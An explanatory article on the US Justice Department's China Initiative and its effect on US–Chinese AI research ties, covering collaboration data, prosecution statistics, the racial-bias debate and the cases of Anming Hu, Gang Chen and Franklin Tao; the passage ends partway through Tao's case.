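# The China Initiative and the decoupling of US–Chinese AI research

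## How were American and Chinese AI research tied together before 2018?

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its declared targets were economic espionage (stealing trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government) and other trade secret theft linked to China. Prosecutors also used it against university scientists, often over unreported Chinese jobs or grants. In the same years, other US agencies investigated researchers whose work they funded, and the government barred some Chinese graduate students from getting student and exchange visas. American and Chinese researchers may then have written fewer papers together and moved less between the two countries, a change usually called "decoupling".

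American and Chinese AI research had many ties before 2018, nearly all of them made by students, professors and companies. The two governments had signed a science agreement in 1979 but did little on AI together. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) points out that by the 2010s each country was the other's largest scientific partner.

### Students who mostly stayed

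American AI departments depended on foreign graduate students. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes came from abroad, and that the number of domestic students had not grown since 1990. China was the largest source of foreign students. Flynn and colleagues report that about a third of the visa holders in US science and engineering doctoral programmes are Chinese.

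*US–China STEM Talent “Decoupling”* (Zwetsloot, 2020) puts the number of Chinese graduate students in computer science, the nearest field with usable data, at about 17,000 in 2018, or 14% of the total. Only an estimated 3,400 of them were doctoral students. Public data lump master's and doctoral students together, so Zwetsloot assumed that the ratio among all international students in the field, roughly four master's students to one doctoral student, also held for Chinese students. The estimate also leaves out people who did AI research in engineering or statistics departments, where Chinese doctoral students were more numerous. There were also perhaps 1,500 Chinese postdoctoral and visiting researchers in computer science, though this figure is even rougher.

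Most Chinese students who finished a US doctorate stayed in the country. Axios (2022) reported that of 55,000 Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015, 90% still lived in the United States in early 2017. CSET found a similar pattern in AI, using career data on 2,000 recent PhD graduates of all nationalities. Over 90% of the Chinese graduates stayed, and of all the graduates who left the United States, fewer than one in five went to China.

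Far fewer students and researchers went from the United States to China. Around 20,000 Americans studied in China in 2018, at least half of them on short exchanges, and Zwetsloot guesses that American researchers there numbered in the hundreds or low thousands. The movement of students was therefore mainly a migration to the United States, and it left American laboratories with a large group of scientists who had studied in China and still knew people there.

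### Laboratories and conferences

Companies also built ties. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recounts. The laboratory grew into Microsoft's largest research centre outside its headquarters, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). Chinese companies opened laboratories in the United States too. In 2014, the search company Baidu opened an AI laboratory in California and hired Andrew Ng of Stanford as its chief scientist.

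Researchers from both countries also sent their best work to the same few conferences. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), by the think tank MacroPolo, looked at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. About a quarter of the 3,824 authors were Chinese by origin, which MacroPolo judged mainly by where they had gone to college. Of these, 59% worked at US institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. Among the 113 authors whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation, ten were Chinese by origin, and all ten worked at US institutions or were about to join one.

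These shares are rough estimates, because MacroPolo traced the careers of a random sample of 69 people, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on either side of the 59%. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* describes a later analysis of the same conference, which found that roughly three-quarters of the China-educated authors worked abroad, 85% of them in the United States. That puts about 64% of the group in the United States, which is within MacroPolo's margin of error. The later analysis also found that the group grew from around 100 authors in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018.

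### What a joint paper is

A joint paper has at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, regardless of the authors' citizenship. A paper by two Chinese citizens at Stanford is American. If one of them then takes a job at a Beijing university, the next paper they write together is joint. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) counts each joint paper once, however many authors it has at institutions in either country.

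Joint US–Chinese papers across all the sciences peaked at about 55,000 in 2017, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. That year, more than a fifth of American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese co-author.

Counts of joint US–Chinese AI papers differ widely. The Stanford AI Index counts 9,660 in 2021 alone, about five times as many as in 2010. If growth was roughly steady, that implies 5,000 to 7,000 in 2017. But the National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) counts only 13,631 from 2003 through 2022. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of an AI paper. The AI Index ran a classifier over a merged collection of databases that includes online preprints, while the Board counted journal and conference papers that a single database, Scopus, files under AI.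 In both counts, the United States and China publish more AI papers together than any other two countries.

The joint share of each country's AI research also depends heavily on the database. By the Board's totals, joint papers were about 10% of American AI papers and 5% of Chinese ones. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a computer science bibliography for 2000 to 2019 and found that, of AI papers with a Chinese author, less than 12% were joint and more than 70% had no foreign partner. The same paper reports a Web of Science search for 2017 to 2021 in which joint papers were about 21% of Chinese AI papers and 29% of American ones. In both the Board's totals and the Web of Science search, joint work was a larger share of American AI research than of Chinese.

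The most detailed study of who wrote joint US–Chinese papers covers nanotechnology. *The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2012) examined the career of each researcher who had written ten or more joint papers between 2007 and 2010. Of the 83 who worked in the United States, 69 came from mainland China and had earned their first degree there.

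AI scientists who moved from China to the United States also seem to have kept working with colleagues in China. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) compared AI scientists who had published in China before moving to the United States with US-based scientists of similar career age, output and citations who had made no such move. After the move, the migrants worked with China-based co-authors at a rate of 42%, against 1.5% for the others. Over the following decade, the migrants' rate rose from 45% to 51%. The study's migrant group leaves out anyone who came to the United States before publishing a first paper, which must include many doctoral students. If some of those students ended up in the comparison group, the true difference between people with and without a past in China is even larger.

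A joint paper is therefore good evidence that particular people worked together, but weak evidence of anything broader, such as an agreement between two universities, money moving between the countries or one side learning more than the other. Often a scientist in the United States is writing with a former classmate, supervisor or student in China. Some joint papers may not involve people in two places, because under the Board's rule one author who lists an address in each country is enough. Plenty of contact also goes uncounted. A paper by a Microsoft researcher in Beijing and a colleague at Tsinghua University is Chinese by address, although MacroPolo would class the Microsoft employee as working for an American institution.

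If a fairly small group of Chinese-born scientists in America accounted for most of the ties between American and Chinese AI research, anything that frightened them could sharply reduce joint research, even without a ban.

AlShebli and colleagues compared joint US–Chinese AI papers with other papers of the same year, team size and lead institution. China-led papers with American co-authors drew more citations throughout 2000–2021, while US-led papers with Chinese co-authors had an advantage only in the last years of that period. The advantage remained when they compared papers by the same senior author, so it cannot be explained by better scientists finding foreign partners more easily, though senior authors may still save their more promising projects for those partners.

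### Talent programmes and second jobs

Many of the scientists central to this network held posts in both countries. Of the 69 Chinese-born nanotechnology authors in the United States, 30 were also chair, adjunct or guest professors in China.

Chinese talent programmes, government schemes that pay researchers abroad to work in or with China, paid for many of these posts. The best known, Thousand Talents, recruited established scientists, and a junior version followed in 2013. The older Cheung Kong Scholars programme funded chairs at Chinese universities. China originally hoped that scientists would come back for good, and some did. Zhenyu Zhang of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, accepted a Thousand Talents offer in 2008 and a full-time job at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2011. Most did not want to move, so China adapted its programmes to let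 them stay abroad and work in both places.

None of this was illegal in itself, and the research was generally legal too. Under a Reagan administration directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. US export controls also exempt university research intended for publication. An American professor could write an AI paper with a colleague in Beijing without asking permission.

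The professor did have to tell the funder about other commitments. The federal government pays for more than half of American academic research, and its agencies require applicants to list their other sources of support and their outside positions, including any foreign salary or second laboratory. These disclosures are meant to stop two funders from paying for the same work and to make sure that a scientist has enough time for the project. Zwetsloot notes that the FBI has called taking Chinese funds "not illegal". Knowingly hiding them from a federal agency can be a crime, however, even when the collaboration itself is legal. That distinction was central to most of what happened to academics after 2018.

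### Why Washington came to see a danger

Until the mid-2010s, American officials mostly treated scientific contact with China as good for both countries. According to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), five years earlier hardly anyone had asked who benefited from American companies' laboratories there.

In 2015 the Chinese government issued Made in China 2025, a plan to build up high-technology industry and rely less on foreign suppliers. China also overtook the United States in the number of AI papers that year, by Min and colleagues' count. In 2017 the government issued a national AI plan with the goal of leading the world by 2030. American complaints about corporate espionage and forced technology transfer predated these plans and had a real basis, and Donald Trump made China's conduct a theme of his 2016 presidential campaign.

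Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing civilian research and technology with its armed forces, extended the same worry to university research. Civilian and military AI research are hard to separate, since a method for recognising objects in photographs also works on pictures from a drone, and the paper that describes it is free to read. American officials increasingly saw joint research in such fields as help for the Chinese military, but it was hard to decide how far to extend this concern. Zwetsloot observes that a broad definition of contributing to the military could include nearly every elite university in China, and so most of the places Chinese AI students came from.

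The concern became policy in the National Security Strategy of December 2017, which proposed tighter visa procedures against "non-traditional intelligence collectors" and possible limits on foreign science students from certain countries. A Pentagon report in 2018 warned that Chinese students "frequently master technologies that later become critical to key military systems", and estimated that they made up 25% of US graduate students in science and engineering. CSET later put the share at 16%.

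Few officials claimed that the typical student was a spy. One senior counterintelligence official said that 99.9% came without bad intent. Officials argued instead that the Chinese state could later put pressure on any of them, or that they might unknowingly pass on something useful. This argument is hard to refute, and it gives no way of telling which students are a risk. The focus on students may also have been misplaced. Richard Lester, an associate provost at MIT, noted that most reported security breaches at universities involved senior researchers. Zwetsloot likewise cites an estimate that about half of the Chinese military scientists who trained abroad went as visiting scholars, for a year at most.

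Chinese students were still at the centre of the debate. In 2018 the Trump administration reportedly came close to refusing visas to all of them, but dropped the idea after an Oval Office meeting because American universities would have lost too much money.

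## What was the China Initiative, and did it find espionage?

Jeff Sessions, Donald Trump's first attorney general, announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, days before he left office. In *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018), he accused China of breaking its 2015 public promise not to target American companies for economic gain. He said the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016, but had charged three people since the start of 2017. It was also prosecuting five cases of trade secret theft meant to benefit the Chinese government.

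Sessions also announced that a grand jury had indicted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, along with the Taiwanese company UMC and three people, over an alleged scheme to steal trade secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and accepted a $60 million fine. A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

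John Demers, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, led the programme with a senior FBI executive, five US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors of their districts) and other department officials. The department also asked all 93 US attorneys and all 56 FBI field offices to look for cases, according to ASEE Prism (2022), a magazine for engineering educators.

The programme had ten official goals, and many had little to do with theft. These included reviewing foreign investment, protecting telephone networks, making Chinese agents of influence register, and finding bribery cases against Chinese companies that competed with American ones. Two goals directly concerned universities. One was to warn them about influence efforts on campus that could threaten academic freedom. The other was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as laboratory and university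 researchers "being coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". This covers much more than stealing trade secrets, and the goal made academics a target from the start.

### What counted as a case

The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case or an official total. The programme created no new crime, so charge sheets didn't identify cases as part of it. The closest thing to an official list was a page on the department's website. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* counted 71 prosecutions on that page in June 2021.

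Internal emails that the Department of Justice later released show how loosely staff kept this list. A spokesman told the Washington Post in August 2021 that it was meant to be comprehensive but was "compiled by humans". He called the absence of Gang Chen, an MIT professor and one of the best-known defendants, a simple oversight. The list did include a man accused of financing the smuggling of at least 1,500 protected turtles to Hong Kong, which surprised Marc Raimondi, a former department spokesman. His own rule was to count any trade secret case with "a nexus to China". About 20 listed cases predated the programme because the department included prosecutions that were still pending when it began.

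The most thorough attempt at a count is a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. Its reporters started from the press releases on the department's page, found the defendants and compared the releases with the court documents, which did not always match. They explained this method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). They also added cases that were missing from the page, such as Chen's.

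They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that about a third of the cases had led to convictions. Both rates are low for federal courts, where most defendants plead guilty, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the prosecutors because many cases were still open and hackers living in China will probably never stand trial.

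The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines two crimes, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets can benefit anyone, including an American competitor. Economic espionage carries higher penalties, and prosecutors must also show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. While preparing the database, one of the magazine's reporters told Raimondi that only 17 of 75 cases on the department's page, or 23%, were for economic espionage. Bloomberg examined 50 listed cases that prosecutors had brought or unsealed since the launch, and found that 20% were under the Act and only three charged actual espionage.

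The largest group in Bloomberg's breakdown, 38%, was researchers and professors charged with fraud or visa fraud. MIT Technology Review counted 23 research-integrity cases, in which people were charged with hiding foreign jobs, grants or affiliations but not with theft. It also found that the programme had shifted towards these cases and away from espionage and hacking. The department's own list shows the same shift, with most of its research-integrity charges dating from 2020 and 2021, more than a year after the launch.

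The department rewrote its page while the reporters were still asking about it. After Raimondi passed on their questions, staff removed the turtle case, which according to one email had "nothing to do with the PRC", and cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal. By MIT Technology Review's count, the department removed 17 cases and 39 defendants on 19 November 2021 and added two cases and five defendants. Officials told government auditors that they had also merged several releases about the same case. The press releases stayed online elsewhere with a note about the outcome, but the programme's own page now showed hardly any of its failures.

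### The security argument

Chinese theft of American technology was a real problem, and some of the programme's cases were strong. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempting economic espionage and trade secret theft. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. The Department of Justice's case list (2021) also includes Xiaorong You, whom a jury convicted of economic espionage in April 2021, and a scientist at a petroleum company who went to prison for stealing information worth more than $1 billion.

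The case of Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who worked in medical research, is good evidence that research laboratories have work worth stealing. They admitted conspiring to steal a hospital's research on children's diseases and sell it in China. Chen had received benefits from the Chinese government in return. Chen was sentenced to 30 months in prison and Zhou to 33.

Officials also argued that China was responsible for most of the problem. The department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. The think tank CSIS likewise found far more known incidents of espionage by China than by any other country, including Russia. It put the cost in the billions of dollars but said that nobody could measure it precisely. Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican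 on the Judiciary Committee, cited an estimate of over $400 billion a year. These estimates support the view that the harm was large, but they vary too widely to be much help in deciding how many prosecutors to assign to it.

Few of the academics prosecuted were accused of theft. Former officials told CBS News, in *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*, that these cases were meant to deter scientists from hiding ties that China could exploit to reach advanced technology. Talent programmes were the main worry. ITIF, in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), argues that economic espionage was a significant part of Thousand Talents, in companies as well as universities. For example, prosecutors said that Haitao Xiang, a scientist at the seed company Monsanto, was selected for a talent programme, quit within a year and tried to take proprietary farming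 software to China. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage.

On this view, a hidden contract with a Chinese university is a warning sign, and waiting for proof of theft means acting too late. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the programme's steering committee, added that there were many disclosure cases partly because espionage takes longer to investigate.

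### Did the cases match the threat?

The China Initiative found some espionage against companies and government agencies. Its cases included intelligence officers, hackers working for the Chinese state and employees who stole designs. It is much less clear how many of these prosecutions would have happened without the programme. Some were under way before it began in November 2018, and the Justice Department told the Washington Post that it had "long been enforcing" the same laws and applied the same standard of proof before and after the launch.

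Some of the real thefts were also less serious than the rhetoric suggested. A jury convicted Shan Shi, who ran a Chinese company's subsidiary in Houston, of conspiring to steal trade secrets but cleared him of economic espionage. The judge described the technology as "relatively pedestrian" and thought Shi could have developed it lawfully.

*Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reports that the Trump administration called academia one of the country's most vulnerable sectors in November 2020, although the programme had by then produced convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage. It also cites the lawyer Peter Toren's analysis of 61 cases, which found nine professors or researchers among the defendants. Prosecutors charged none of the nine with economic espionage, and most faced charges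 of grant fraud or false statements. MIT Technology Review later identified 14 research-integrity cases involving suspected members of Thousand Talents, none of which included an accusation of passing American intellectual property to China.

The department's figures through August 2021 were not much better. Since the launch it had brought or resolved nine prosecutions for economic espionage, seven for trade secret theft and 12 for fraud on universities or funders. It counted four convictions in the espionage and theft cases and four in the fraud cases. Two of the fraud convictions were of a married couple who had spent university and grant money on themselves. Prosecutors later added charges about undisclosed work in China, but the couple pleaded guilty only to the original fraud, which a senior official conceded had no bearing on national security.

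Christopher Wray, the FBI director, often said the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 10 hours, which comes to almost 900 a year. But as the Justice Department told reporters who asked about the figure, an FBI investigation can be purely for intelligence, with no plan to prosecute. Opening a case is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. The department didn't count how many such cases it declined or closed without charges, so outsiders could not work out how often suspicion was justified.

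In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers whom it had suspected of hiding ties to China's military. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) describes internal reports in which FBI analysts had warned that a link to the military's civilian service was an "unreliable indicator" that someone was concealing anything, and even less reliable as a sign of technology transfer.

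*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on where theft happens. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, did the study with the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He collected 190 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020, with 276 defendants, and found that only 3% of the cases alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. Kim concludes that prosecutors were looking for spies where they were least likely to find them.

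That conclusion is a little too strong. The Act protects secrets, and academics publish most of what they learn, so universities would account for few cases even if a foreign government were systematically collecting their unpublished work. The 3% does show that the crime named in the programme's announcement was rare in universities. If the real worry was legal transfer of useful knowledge, a criminal programme against theft was a poor way to address it.

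The deterrence argument still holds despite these numbers, because it does not depend on any of the academics being a spy. Lelling welcomed the effect of letters that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had sent about researchers in Thousand Talents. He said it was good to have "a little bit of fear out there". Some scientists probably did disclose more as a result, but fear can just as easily make a scientist give up a lawful collaboration as report a second salary. Lelling later said that the programme had "drifted" and that the department should shut down parts of it, to avoid "needlessly chilling" work with Chinese partners.

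Carol Lam, another former US attorney, thought that the programme's design had caused the drift. Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage “Initiative” Brings Little Relief* recounts her argument that it gave agents and prosecutors "perverse incentives" to stretch the facts to meet expectations. According to the Brennan Center, an office that needs results for a China programme starts with people who have some link to China and then looks for an offence. It is easier to find an incomplete form than to prove trade secret theft. This explanation fits the shift towards research-integrity cases well, but a real increase in concern about talent programmes would have produced much the same pattern.

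### The dispute over racial bias

Critics often cited the finding that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, because a programme against the Chinese state will mostly catch people with ties to China, and some of the defendants were Chinese military or intelligence officers. It is harder to determine whether the department treated people of Chinese descent worse than others in a similar position.

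Kim's study is the main attempt to answer the question with data. Court records do not give a defendant's race, so Kim and his helpers inferred it from names. They counted 137 defendants with Western names, 104 with Chinese names and 25 with other Asian names. They treated defendants as US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign. Kim found large differences between the groups.

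| Kim's findings, 1996–2020 | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 25% |
| Average sentence after conviction | 12 months | 27 months |
| Summoned to court rather than arrested | 62% | 22% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Charges announced in a department press release | 51% | 83% |

The first row is the most important. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, a similar share of each group should avoid conviction. The much higher share among Chinese defendants suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence. The share was higher still, at one in three, among Asian defendants whom Kim coded as US citizens.

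Kim describes these people as possibly innocent or falsely accused, but acknowledges that prosecutors also drop charges for other reasons, such as when a court refuses to admit key evidence. Cases may also be harder to prove when witnesses and documents are in China. The one-in-three figure is based on a small sample, since by Kim's percentages only about 70 defendants were Asian Americans. Kim also could not control for the value of the stolen secrets, so Chinese defendants may have received longer sentences because they took more valuable ones. The bail gap is harder to explain, since only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled. That defendant was a Chinese citizen, but 25 other Chinese citizens on bail did not flee.

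The study's biggest limitation here is that it mostly covers an earlier period. Only 52 of the 276 defendants were charged under Trump, some of them before the programme began. The share of defendants who were of Chinese descent rose sharply around 2009, under Barack Obama, from 16% until 2008 to a majority afterwards. Kim also excluded prosecutions that did not allege trade secret theft, which left out nearly all the professors whose cases caused the outcry. The study is decent evidence that the department treated Chinese defendants differently over many years, but it cannot show that the China Initiative made this worse.

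MIT Technology Review also noted that Kim found 46% of defendants were accused of stealing for someone in China, far below the department's 80% and 60%. Most of this gap probably comes from counting different things. The 80% refers only to economic espionage, which by definition requires a foreign beneficiary, and only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants faced that charge. Kim's sample also goes back to 1996, when cases involving China were rarer. His finding that 42% of defendants allegedly stole for an American person or business is still useful, because the department's figures give the impression that trade secret theft is mainly a Chinese activity.

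The department denied any bias. Merrick Garland, attorney general under Joe Biden, told Congress that the department never investigated or prosecuted anyone because of ethnic identity. Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the programme and reported no indication of racial bias. He also said there was no evidence that prosecutors had lowered their standards for people with ties to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US ending China Initiative amid concerns over racial profiling*.

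Olsen's finding deserves some weight, because he could see files that Kim could not. But he described the review as "forward-looking" and said its main question was whether the programme still suited the department's needs. It lasted about three months. A proper test of bias would also need to cover people whom agents investigated but never charged, and the department had admitted that it did not track cases it declined to prosecute. A review of this kind could have found deliberate prejudice in a file, but it was poorly suited to detecting a tendency to look first, and harder, at people with Chinese names.

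### How the programme ended

Olsen closed the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 in a speech at George Mason University, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He defended the motives behind it and said that the Chinese government "stands apart" as a threat, but he objected to grouping cases under the name of one country. He said this had encouraged a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and had cost it trust among Chinese Americans, whom Beijing also targets and whose help investigators need. Scientists had told him that the grant-fraud cases were creating a "chilling atmosphere", although he told reporters that he had found no evidence that the programme kept talented researchers away.

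A Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats replaced the China Initiative and covered Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. Little beyond the name changed for espionage, hacking and export cases, but the new policy helped academics more. The National Security Division would supervise their cases directly and assess whether there was evidence of intent to deceive, whether the omission mattered to the funder, and whether national or economic security was involved. Civil or administrative penalties might be enough for cases that didn't meet the standard for prosecution. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and settled the matter with their funding agency would be less likely to face prosecution. Many of the earlier academic cases would have had difficulty meeting these criteria.

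Reactions split by party. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, called the programme the "wrong solution to a real problem", as Ambrose reported in *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (2022). Grassley (2022) wrote to Olsen that Olsen had accepted that the threat was real and rejected the charge of racism, but had cancelled the programme anyway to satisfy "unfounded perceptions". This fairly describes the tension in Olsen's position, but his decision can be defended without settling whether there was bias. Witnesses can stay silent and scientists can leave because they believe a programme is biased, even if they are wrong, and dropping the name did not stop prosecutors from charging spies. Grassley made a stronger point when he complained that Olsen had held listening sessions with the programme's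 critics but had apparently made no similar effort to hear from its supporters.

The speech did not end the prosecutions already under way. Olsen said he was "comfortable" with the pending cases, and CBS News counted six still open against researchers.

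## What happened to the academics who were charged?

A second job in China was legal in itself, so prosecutors in research-integrity cases relied on two broad federal crimes, wire fraud and making a false statement. They argued that professors committed these crimes by hiding the job from a university or funder. Prosecutors had little success in court with this argument. Of the four best-known cases, those against Anming Hu, Gang Chen and Franklin Tao eventually failed, and only Charles Lieber's conviction stood.

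### How an undisclosed job became a crime

A US research grant normally goes to a university, which spends it on the professor's project. Professors report their outside jobs and income to the university, whose grants office uses the information in grant applications. The university also certifies to the funding agency that it meets the agency's conditions. A professor who leaves out a job in China may therefore, without dealing with the government directly, cause the university to give the government a false assurance.

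To prove wire fraud, prosecutors had to show that the professor had a scheme to defraud someone, used an interstate electronic message such as an email to carry it out, and intended to take money or property. The property in these cases was mostly grant money, though prosecutors sometimes added the professor's own salary. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years.

A false-statement charge carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully made a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's authority, but need not prove that the defendant tried to get money. The charge can also apply if the defendant made the statement to someone other than the agency, such as a university, or caused another person to make it.

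Under both laws the lie must also be material, which means roughly that it could have influenced a decision the agency had to make. The official in charge need not have believed the statement, or even read it. Prosecutors also had to show that the professor knew the answer was false, so a blank space on a form was not enough by itself. For fraud, they had to show as well that the professor was trying to obtain someone's money.

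Some professors also faced tax charges, which were much easier to prove. Americans must declare foreign income and report larger foreign bank accounts, regardless of what a university or funder requires them to disclose.

### Anming Hu

Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the 12th professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the China Initiative and the first to go to trial, according to CSET. His case centered on a law that has barred NASA since 2011 from funding bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies.

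Hu also had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. His contract set his pay at about $4,700 a month, depending on how much he worked, and required him to spend at least two months a year in Beijing. Between 2013 and 2019, he answered "no" to questions about outside employment on six Tennessee disclosure forms. In those years he worked on two NASA projects worth $60,000 and $50,000. Prosecutors charged him in February 2020 with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. They said he had hidden the Beijing job so that the university would wrongly assure NASA it was obeying the China rule.

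According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), the investigation began because the FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku suspected economic espionage, based on information that Hu belonged to Thousand Talents. Hu denied this in an interview in April 2018. Sadiku testified that he believed him, but he kept investigating. He learned about the NASA grants from Hu in that interview, and then had to look up how NASA grants worked.

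Sadiku also admitted at the trial that he had falsely told the university Hu was linked to the Chinese military, and had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI watched Hu for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. This suggests that the FBI was looking for a charge after failing to confirm its first suspicion, though it doesn't bear directly on whether Hu committed fraud.

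The evidence that Hu concealed his Beijing job was mixed. He did not list it on his forms, but he gave the university annual reports listing publications that named both of his employers. The NASA investigator had not read these reports, and Sadiku had not read all of them. In 2016, Hu also attached a letter from a Beijing University of Technology colleague to a draft NASA proposal, which would be odd if he wanted to hide the connection. A scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told him to leave the letter out because NASA did not allow such collaboration.

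Judge Thomas Varlan thought this exchange was perhaps the prosecution's best evidence. It showed that Hu knew he could not work with a Chinese institution on a NASA project, but not that he knew a separate job in Beijing disqualified him. The University of Tennessee's grants staff had told him that, as they understood it, the restriction did not apply to faculty.

Before the university signed the agreement for the second project in 2018, its head of research administration knew of possible trouble with Hu. She asked the university's lawyers to check with federal agents and was told to go ahead. Prosecutors then based one of the wire fraud counts on the email that sent the signed agreement to NASA.

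The jury could not agree after three days, and Varlan declared a mistrial in June 2021. Prosecutors said they would retry Hu, but on 9 September Varlan acquitted him on all counts. A judge can do this only if no rational jury could convict, even on the reading of the evidence most favourable to the prosecution.

Varlan threw out the fraud charges because NASA had received the research it paid for, and its own investigator testified that Hu "did not steal money from NASA". Prosecutors argued that NASA had bargained for research by someone who would not put NASA in breach of the China rule. Varlan rejected this with an example from an earlier case. A man who pretends that his child is ill so that a neighbour will come over and change a dollar has tricked her, but he has defrauded her only if the dollar is fake.

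The judge's other reason for acquitting Hu was that prosecutors had not proved intent. Hu first left out the Beijing job in 2013, more than two years before he applied for NASA money, and the first application began when someone on NASA's side approached him. The false-statement charges failed for a similar reason. Hu did not know the rule applied to him, so he could not have knowingly caused a false assurance about it.

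Varlan assumed for the sake of argument that Hu had meant to deceive his university, and still found no fraud. He never found that Hu had been open with it. The university, which had dismissed Hu, took him back in February 2022.

### Gang Chen

On 14 January 2021, FBI agents arrested Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and an American citizen since 2000. Prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese affiliations out of a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. They also charged him with failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return.

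The prosecutors' account of Chen's funding also included about $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that this money was for a collaboration between the two institutions, which Chen directed for MIT. More than 100 of Chen's colleagues signed a letter protesting his arrest.

Prosecutors dropped all charges against Chen on 20 January 2022. Thomas (2022), in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*, explains that the Department of Energy had told prosecutors that Chen had not been obliged to disclose the activities in question, and that they would not have changed the decision to fund him. Either point alone made the grant charge very hard to sustain. MIT grant administrators had already told prosecutors in early 2021 that the form did not ask for such ties, but by then Chen was facing trial.

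No court ruled on the evidence, so the dismissal clarifies the law less than Hu's acquittal does. It mainly shows how prosecutors prepared these cases, since they could have asked the Energy Department what its form required before arresting anyone.

Chen later said that prosecutors had offered him a deal without a guilty plea, which he refused because he feared it would not clear his name. His postdoctoral researchers had moved to other groups by then, and he was in no hurry to apply for federal money again. He argued that the prosecutors' theory could have made thousands of professors criminals for not listing every routine activity abroad. His argument probably holds for small unpaid roles such as reviewing proposals, but it would not cover a professor who hid a full-time job.

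### Franklin Tao

Tao came much closer to hiding a full-time job. He was a tenured chemist at the University of Kansas, with grants from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine.

Feng Tao's case also began with an accusation of spying. A visiting scholar who was angry about authorship of a paper demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations. Writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Moritz (2024) records that the FBI found no evidence of espionage but did find signs of a second professorship at Fuzhou University in China.

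Tao had applied in 2017 to the Cheung Kong Scholars programme, with Fuzhou as his sponsor. *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, the trial judge's ruling of September 2022, describes a draft contract that offered about $85,000 a year, $3 million for research and $1.5 million for equipment. The draft required him to work full-time in Fuzhou and take no salary elsewhere. Tao recorded telephone calls in which he asked colleagues how he might keep both jobs. He told one colleague at Kansas that the offer came from Germany. He told another professor that saying nothing would "definitely be problematic" if anyone looked into it.

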